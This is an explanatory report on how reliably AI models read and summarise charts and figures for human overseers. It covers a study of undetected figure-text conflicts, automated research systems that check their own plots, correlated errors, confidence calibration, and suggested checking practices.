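*When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models check claims against figures and tables without being told to. The models received 31 manuscripts from PRISMM-Bench, each with a documented conflict between a claim and a figure or table, but were not told about the conflicts. In one manuscript, a caption describes three set-ups, one each for mixed, visual and textual inputs, but the diagram shows a photograph going into the text set-up. This conflict can't be found from the paper's text alone.

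Six models received images of every page and a request for a thorough, critical review that cited figures where useful. The prompt didn't mention an error and told the models not to assume there was one. Each model reviewed four versions of each paper, twice each. Two versions were unmodified, one had a border around the flawed figure, and one had a border around an unrelated figure. The border made no clear difference, so the main results combine all 1,445 reviews the models returned.

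The flawed figure came up in 60.6% of the reviews. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.4, which was also one of the six reviewing models, graded each review against the documented conflict. They judged that only 47 reviews (3.3%) diagnosed the conflict. Another 23.2% questioned the figure in some way, but the graders did not accept the diagnosis.

Mentioning a figure wasn't a sign that the model had detected a flaw in it either. In 25 of the manuscripts, Zhang and colleagues compared the flawed figure or table with the nearest sound one. Reviews mentioned the flawed one 57.9% of the time and the sound one 53.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. An overseer therefore can't infer from a fluent paragraph about a figure that the model compared the figure with the text.

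Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 accepted reviews, or 15.3% of all the reviews it wrote. The other five models wrote the remaining 10, or 0.8% of their combined total. GPT-5.4 mentioned the flawed figure in about three quarters of its 241 reviews but diagnosed the conflict in two.

### What happens when someone names the figure

Zhang and colleagues then ran a separate experiment on the same manuscripts, changing what the models received. Each row of the table covers 186 reviews, one by each model for each paper.

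| What the model received | Accepted diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The paper | 4.3% |
| The paper and an instruction to check for contradictions | 7.0% |
| The paper and the name of the flawed figure | 20.4% |
| The paper, the name and the instruction | 17.2% |
| The paper, with three figures the model had chosen itself | 4.8% |

Naming the figure, without any hint that it was flawed, raised the rate by 16 points. The instruction to check for contradictions had no clear effect. When the prompt didn't name the figure, the plausible range for the instruction's effect was from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 9, so a modest benefit is possible. Still, engineers shouldn't expect much from adding "check that the figures match the text" to a prompt.

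When the figure was named, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the conflict in 45.2% of reviews and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.5%, though each rate is based on 31 reviews. GPT-5 nano still caught none. Across the models, about four in five reviews still missed the conflict, but more of the near misses discussed the right part of the figure and described a different problem with it. In a smaller experiment on 14 papers, the researchers supplied both the relevant crop of the figure and the conflicting clause. Reviews caught the conflict 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.6% on the same papers when only the figure was named. The sample is too small to show which approach works better.

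In 20 of the manuscripts, the evidence of a conflict was only in the drawing, such as the route of an arrow or the height of a bar. Models that received only the text diagnosed none of these conflicts in 120 reviews. They diagnosed 1.7% when they also received the page images, and 15.8% when the figure was named as well.

For the last row of the table, the model first ranked the figures and tables most central to the paper's claims, then checked its top three for contradictions. The flawed figure made the top three in only 64 of 186 runs (34%). The model diagnosed four conflicts in those runs and five in the rest. When the researchers named the figure and gave the same instruction, the model diagnosed about 20% of conflicts. At that rate on the 64 runs, its total would have risen from 9 to 18, just under 10% of all runs. Most of the shortfall therefore came from choosing the wrong figures.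 This isn't very surprising, since authors probably check their central figures most carefully.

A script could request a separate check of each of the 15 figures in the engineer's report without anyone knowing which one is flawed. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and false alarms might make it impractical. When they named the flawed figure, a panel of models without the answer key found that 44.1% of the reviews asserted some contradiction, more than twice the share accepted as diagnosing the documented one. The researchers never named a sound figure, so nobody knows how often the models would object to one. If they objected 30% of the time, the 14 sound figures in the engineer's report would produce about four false alarms, and the check of the flawed figure would have perhaps a one-in-five chance of catching the real conflict.

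### How far to trust these rates

The rates are probably too high for the models tested. Two of the researchers read 100 of the open-ended reviews without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had judged them. They jointly confirmed only 10 of the 19 accepted reviews they could reach a decision on, and none of the rejected ones. If the same share held for all 47 accepted reviews, the true rate would be under 2%, but the sample is too small to be confident of that.

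One manuscript also supplied 10 of the 47 accepted diagnoses, and the documented conflict between its table and figure may not be a real one. The table lists how often a search selected each set of inputs, while the figure shows how well agents performed after training with them. The most frequently selected set needn't perform best. Without this manuscript, the rate falls to 2.65%.

Nobody audited the experiment in which the figure was named, so comparing its rows assumes that the graders were about equally lenient in each. The 20.4% comes from only 31 papers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 28%. The study also has no human comparison. At least one reviewer caught each conflict, but others who read the same paper may have missed it.

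Current models could do considerably better. On Chartography, the best models in November scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues also ran the three GPT models at low reasoning effort, and in PRISMM-Bench, raising GPT-5's effort from minimal to high lifted its average from 44.0% to 53.9%. More accurate chart reading should help with the conflicts that models miss even when told which figure to check. It would help less with deciding which figure to examine, and there are no results yet on how well the newest models do that.

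### Research systems that check their own plots

Some automated research systems avoid having to choose which plots to check by sending every plot to a multimodal model. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI that runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them. It checks plots at two points, one of which is after each experiment. There, a multimodal model looks for problems such as missing legends, unclear labels and misleading displays. If it finds any, the system marks the experiment as "buggy" and may try to repair it.

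While writing the paper, the system takes a screenshot of each figure and its caption and collects the passages that cite the figure by number. The model then checks whether each figure matches its caption, whether it is clear, and whether it appears twice. This is close to the figure-by-figure check that the engineer's script could run. But the check would miss a claim in the abstract that depends on a figure without citing it.

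Yamada and colleagues call the resulting improvement significant but don't quantify it, and their best-known example suggests that the check misses a lot. One of the system's papers scored high enough for acceptance at a conference workshop. When the researchers read it closely, they found a caption that misinterpreted the validation loss (the error on data held out from training) and a figure that contradicted the text by showing one model clearly beating another. The check should catch both kinds of conflict. Neither of the two published workshop reviews mentions them, so human reviewers can miss such errors too.

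A later paper on The AI Scientist, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), still lists duplicated figures among the system's common failures. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), models score published figures using each figure's caption and the paragraphs that cite it. The paper names caption verification as the main remaining gap.

*Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) treats each new plot as a checkpoint. GPT-4o first lists what the plot should show if the work is correct. A multimodal model then compares the plot with this list, without seeing the code, and either lets the work continue or sends it back with a list of problems.

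In one example, the system had to plot the strength of ripples in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. According to the list, the highest peak should have been near 220 on the horizontal axis, with a height of about 5,600. The plot had a peak near 900 that was thousands of times too high. A debugging agent traced both errors to a line of code that multiplied the values by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/(2π) a second time, where ℓ is the horizontal position. That factor is about 7,700 at ℓ = 220 and grows with ℓ, so it also pushed the peak to the right. After the system removed the extra factor, the plot passed.

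Gandhi and colleagues did measure a gain, on ten tasks in which the system had to discover that a standard model didn't fit some data and find one that did. The coding agents solved two or three tasks with no feedback. The full system solved five with a judge that read only text. When the judge could see the plots, the system solved seven with GPT-4o as judge and eight with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each system attempted each task only once, so this is weak evidence. With Gemini as judge, seeing the plots changed the outcome of three tasks, all for the better. If the plots made no difference, three changes would still all go the same way a quarter of the time. Another limitation is that the tasks test whether a judge can spot a pattern in data, such as a dip in the middle of a peak, rather than whether it can check a written claim against a figure.

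Images can also reveal errors in fluid simulations that the logs don't show. For example, a simulation can use the wrong geometry and still finish without a warning. In *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a multimodal model inspects images of the simulated flow before the system accepts a result. The researchers planted 16 failures that the usual software checks had missed, and the model caught 14. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 98%, and planted failures may be easier to see than accidental ones.

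All these systems tell the model what to compare: a figure with its caption, a plot with a list of expected features, or a flow image with the experiment's requirements. That makes the comparison easier, but an error that produces the expected picture will still pass the check. In the AI Scientist-v2 paper that reached the workshop's standard, about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. Such overlap tends to raise test accuracy, so the plot looks like a success. Yamada and colleagues found the overlap by examining the code.

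## How much a chart summary can be trusted

Most tests score one answer at a time, but an overseer acts on a whole summary. The claim "None of the panels shows instability" about a six-panel figure depends on six readings, and a fuller report on a run could easily depend on 20. If each reading is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 will be right in 0.95²⁰ of reports, or 36%. For 95% of reports to be free of errors, each reading would have to be right 99.7% of the time.

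### Errors that come together

Real errors are correlated, because a crowded legend or a logarithmic axis makes every reading from that panel harder. With 20 readings and a 5% error rate, the average is still one error per report, but the errors are concentrated in fewer reports. In the extreme case, a single mistake, such as following last week's line, would make all 20 readings wrong, so 5% of reports would be entirely wrong and the rest would have no errors.

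A more likely case lies in between. Suppose a model reads 80% of figures (the easy ones) with 99% accuracy and the other 20% (the hard ones) with 79% accuracy, which still averages 95%. About 66% of all reports would then be free of errors, but the rate would be 82% for easy figures and 1% for hard ones. The engineer therefore needs to know whether last night's figure is easy or hard.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compares how often models are right on a single try with how often they are right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in families of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family, their scores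 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The model gave 16 answers per family, four for each of four variants. If its errors were independent, 97% accuracy would mean getting all 16 right in only 61% of families, so the errors must have clustered in certain families. Even so, the model made at least one error in about one family in seven.

These questions aren't specifically about charts, but 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Each family also started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a similar test with 2,876 visual questions, cautions that such tests check a prerequisite for reliable help, not the reliability of a whole system.

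### Asking again

An engineer who doubts a report can run the model again, but if the first run made a mistake, the second often will too. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 45.0% of its attempts on *Chartography* in July, and its pass rate had an estimated variance between tasks of about 0.185. After failing a task once, the model would therefore fail it again about 89% of the time, since (0.55² + 0.185) / 0.55 ≈ 0.89. If attempts were independent, it would fail again 55% of the time.

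Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, gave models three tries at each of 161 questions about images from biology laboratories, including flow cytometry plots and evolutionary trees. The two best models averaged 26.5%. If each try had had an independent 26.5% chance of being right, these models would have answered 60% of the questions correctly at least once and 2% correctly all three times. In fact, no model answered more than about 40% correctly at least once, and the best answered a little under 17% correctly all three times.

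Reading a chart several times does help with random errors. Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, had models turn each chart into a table up to 20 times and took the median reading for each cell. On 1,000 generated charts without printed values, this raised one model's score from 35.1 to 43.2 out of 100, and four others' by 0.8 to 3.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8 in a single run, so choosing a better model mattered far more.

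The spread of the readings also gives a rough warning. If *m* is the median and *v* stands for the individual readings, the researchers measure disagreement as

*u* = median of |*v* − *m*| / |*m*|

Suppose five runs read the engineer's accuracy line as 61, 62, 62, 63 and 70. The median is 62, the typical deviation is 1, and *u* is 1.6%. Berkane and colleagues warn that *u* can also be low when a model is consistently wrong. If all five runs follow last week's line by mistake and read 60, *u* is zero and the wrong value looks certain. Averaged over whole charts, more disagreement was associated with lower accuracy, but the correlations were only −0.30 to −0.37.

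### Asking another model

A second opinion from another company's model may be less independent than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

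Those were text questions, but models share errors on images too. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 open models on questions about photographs. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family, such as the Qwen2.5 models, and 0.53 across families. Under a standard formula, *n* models with an error correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent models, so three models from different families would be equivalent to about 1.5. In the biology test, four of the ten models made the same mistake when ranking bands on a gel, treating two that differed by 5% as equal.

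A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

A rough calculation combines the figures from Kim and Bugaud. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, their errors are independent, and each question has three wrong options, only about 0.4% of the answers they agree on would be wrong. With an error correlation of 0.53 and a 60% chance of making the same mistake when both are wrong, the share rises to about 4%. That is still below 10%, but about ten times the share with independent errors. Disagreement is more useful to the engineer, because it shows that at least one model is wrong and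 which reading to check.

### Rare events

As an illustration, suppose a team has 1,000 panels, 10 of them abnormal. A model that reads them flags 90% of the abnormal panels and wrongly flags 5% of the normal ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 abnormal panels | 9 | 1 |
| 990 normal panels | about 50 | about 940 |

Only about 15% of the panels the model flags are actually abnormal, even though it judges 95% of all panels correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on this task, because a program that called every panel normal would be right 99% of the time.

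The model is still useful here. Someone who checks the 59 or so flagged panels will find nine of the ten problems, compared with fewer than one, on average, in 59 panels chosen at random. But a team that reads only a summary listing nine problems will miss the tenth, just as it would have without the model.

If errors were independent between runs, a second run could remove most of the false alarms, because only two or three of the 50 would recur. But if the charts themselves cause the errors, for example through axes that magnify tiny variations, most of the false alarms will recur.

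### How people judge what they cannot see

An engineer who reads a chart summary without the chart has to judge it from the text alone. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) put people in a similar position. Participants read a question about a photo, along with a model's answer and explanation, and had to say whether the answer was right without seeing the photo. In one example, the model said a photo was taken at noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building, but didn't say what time the clock showed.

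Some participants also saw a quality score, which multiplied two numbers:

- Visual fidelity: one model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and a model that can see the image answers them. The number is the share of details it confirms.
- Contrastiveness: a language model estimates how strongly the explanation supports the given answer compared with the alternatives.

On one of the two sets of questions, the combined score made participants' judgements 11.1 percentage points more accurate and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Results on the other set were similar. Whether the score was labelled "visual fidelity" or "AI confidence" made little difference. The benefit depended more on how well the score matched the model's real accuracy, which explained about 60% of the variation in benefit across the kinds of score that He and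 colleagues compared.

The same method could work for charts. A script could check the claim "Held-out accuracy levels off near 62% after step 4,000" by sending the figure to another model with the questions "Does the line for this run end near 62%?" and "Is it nearly flat after step 4,000?" But the second model might make the same mistakes as the first. Visual fidelity also covers only the details an explanation mentions, so a summary that left out the doubled answer length wouldn't get a lower score.

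No published study seems to have measured how much engineers rely on a model's written summary of a chart. The closest study is *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), in which people with little experience of data visualisation made and interpreted charts with ChatGPT. Several trusted the charts because they looked clear, and missed design flaws. ChatGPT didn't point out a problem with any of the 42 charts the researchers classed as unusable or less usable.

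Blind and low-vision people have a lot of experience relying on descriptions they can't check by sight. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study, one participant knew the subject well enough to catch a wrong measurement that the system had given without expressing any doubt. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) accepted short answers when little was at stake, but wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm answers about medication labels or medical reports.

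*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) also describes the habit of retaking a photo from another angle or against another background. An engineer could similarly redraw a panel with a different axis range or colours. This may remove whatever caused the mistake, which rerunning the model on the same picture would not do.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI diagram tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Participants who saw more errors used the tool less. An engineer who never opens the figures won't see the errors, so months of wrong summaries could seem correct. That could be dangerous, since *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people accepted wrong AI advice most often when their trust was highest.

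Experts can also trust a model too readily. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes a case in which clinicians said they trusted some models because they had been validated on large datasets from several countries. That is a good reason to trust a model on average, but it doesn't show whether the model has read a particular image correctly.

### Stated confidence

The engineer could ask the reader model to rate its confidence. Lau and colleagues had nine models do this for each answer, on a scale of 1 to 5. Two of the models rated more than 96% of their answers 4 or 5, leaving too few low ratings to compare. For the other seven, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. But no model was right on more than 30% of its high-confidence answers.

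Training can bring a model's average confidence closer to its average accuracy, but that may not help with an individual chart. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet a reader can't use its confidence to decide which panel to check.

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested small open models by replacing a model's description of an image with a different one and measuring how much its confidence changed. Confidence barely changed in about 40% of comparisons for the base model and in 82% to 90% for a version trained for better calibration.

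They also found that a model's confidence didn't fall consistently after it wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in its reasoning. In one case, the base model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10. With small models like these, an overseer may therefore learn something from hesitation in the reasoning that the final rating doesn't reflect.

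Other evidence is more favourable and shows that models have some information about their own errors. When *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave models a chance to withhold answers, they withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Misread images may be the hardest errors for models to recognise. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed 1,000 answers and traced most of the confident wrong ones to visual details that the model had misperceived or invented.

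It makes sense to use confidence to decide which readings to check first, but a high rating is no reason to skip a check.

### Good enough for what?

The case for relying on these summaries is strong. Models improved greatly during 2026, and image tools and source data remove many of the remaining errors. Without a summary, charts often get less scrutiny than a careful expert would give them. Experts took an average of 16 minutes to answer a question in the biology test and write out their reasons, and nobody will spend that long on each of 1,000 panels. The engineer in the running example didn't open the figure at all, so a model that catches nine problems out of ten would be a big improvement.

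The case against trusting chart summaries is that overseers can't see the errors that remain, and that a model can read every value correctly but leave out the one that matters. When models reviewed whole papers without being told which figure conflicted with the text, they diagnosed the conflict in only 3.3% of reviews. Nobody has yet tested the newest models this way.

I think the evidence supports using models to sort charts, draft reports and answer specific questions, and that for many teams this will be better than what they do now. It doesn't support relying on a summary alone for a decision that would be hard to reverse. How models compare with busy engineers is still a guess, because nobody seems to have tested both on the same training charts.

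### Practices for overseers

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose each of the engineer's six panels has a 1% chance of showing a serious fault on a given night, and the summary misses 10% of such faults. The chance of a missed fault is then about 0.6% per night. If a missed fault wastes eight hours of training, the average loss is about three minutes a night, so spending a minute looking at the figure is worthwhile. If the fault could lead a company to release an unsafe system, far more checking is justified.

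The table lists some practices and the evidence for them.

| Practice | Errors it can reveal or prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the source data | Misread values | Tested in PlotGround, where it removed about three quarters of wrong answers |
| Require each value with its panel, line and ticks | Wrong line, panel or scale | No test with overseers |
| Repeat the reading and compare | Random slips | Berkane and colleagues tested it on chart extraction |
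| Have another model check each statement | Invented or misread details | He and colleagues tested it on photos |
| Include charts with known faults | Missed faults and false alarms | Common in research, but no test as a routine for overseers |
| Inspect a random sample | Anything a person can see | No test with chart summaries |

For a routine overnight report, it may be enough to calculate the numbers from the log with a script and show the chart beside the summary. If the summary could lead someone to stop a run or choose between two models, the reader model should also give the location of every value it used, such as "62%, accuracy panel, dark blue line, between the ticks for 60% and 64%".

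When figures support a safety claim, a person should look at them, have the source data, and ask what the figures leave out. In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues recorded whether each system's developers disclosed how they selected their results, because a good result may be the best of many attempts. A reader model can describe a chart of the best run perfectly and still give no sign that 30 other runs failed.

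The engineer could test a reader model by altering the logs of some old runs, for example by doubling the answer length halfway through or adding a short loss spike. The usual script would draw the figures, and the model would get the usual request, with no hint that anything was wrong. The test should also include unaltered runs, to measure false alarms. If the model reports 45 of 50 planted faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%. The engineer should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the plotting script changes.

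Planted faults cover only the problems that someone thought of, so people should also inspect figures chosen at random, including ones the model called normal. If they inspect 60 unflagged panels and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged panels contain one. They would probably still not find a particular missed fault, since in the example with 1,000 panels, the sample would include the one missed panel only about 6% of the time. But regular inspection would show the team some of the model's mistakes, and the experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggests that people rely on a tool less when they see it fail.
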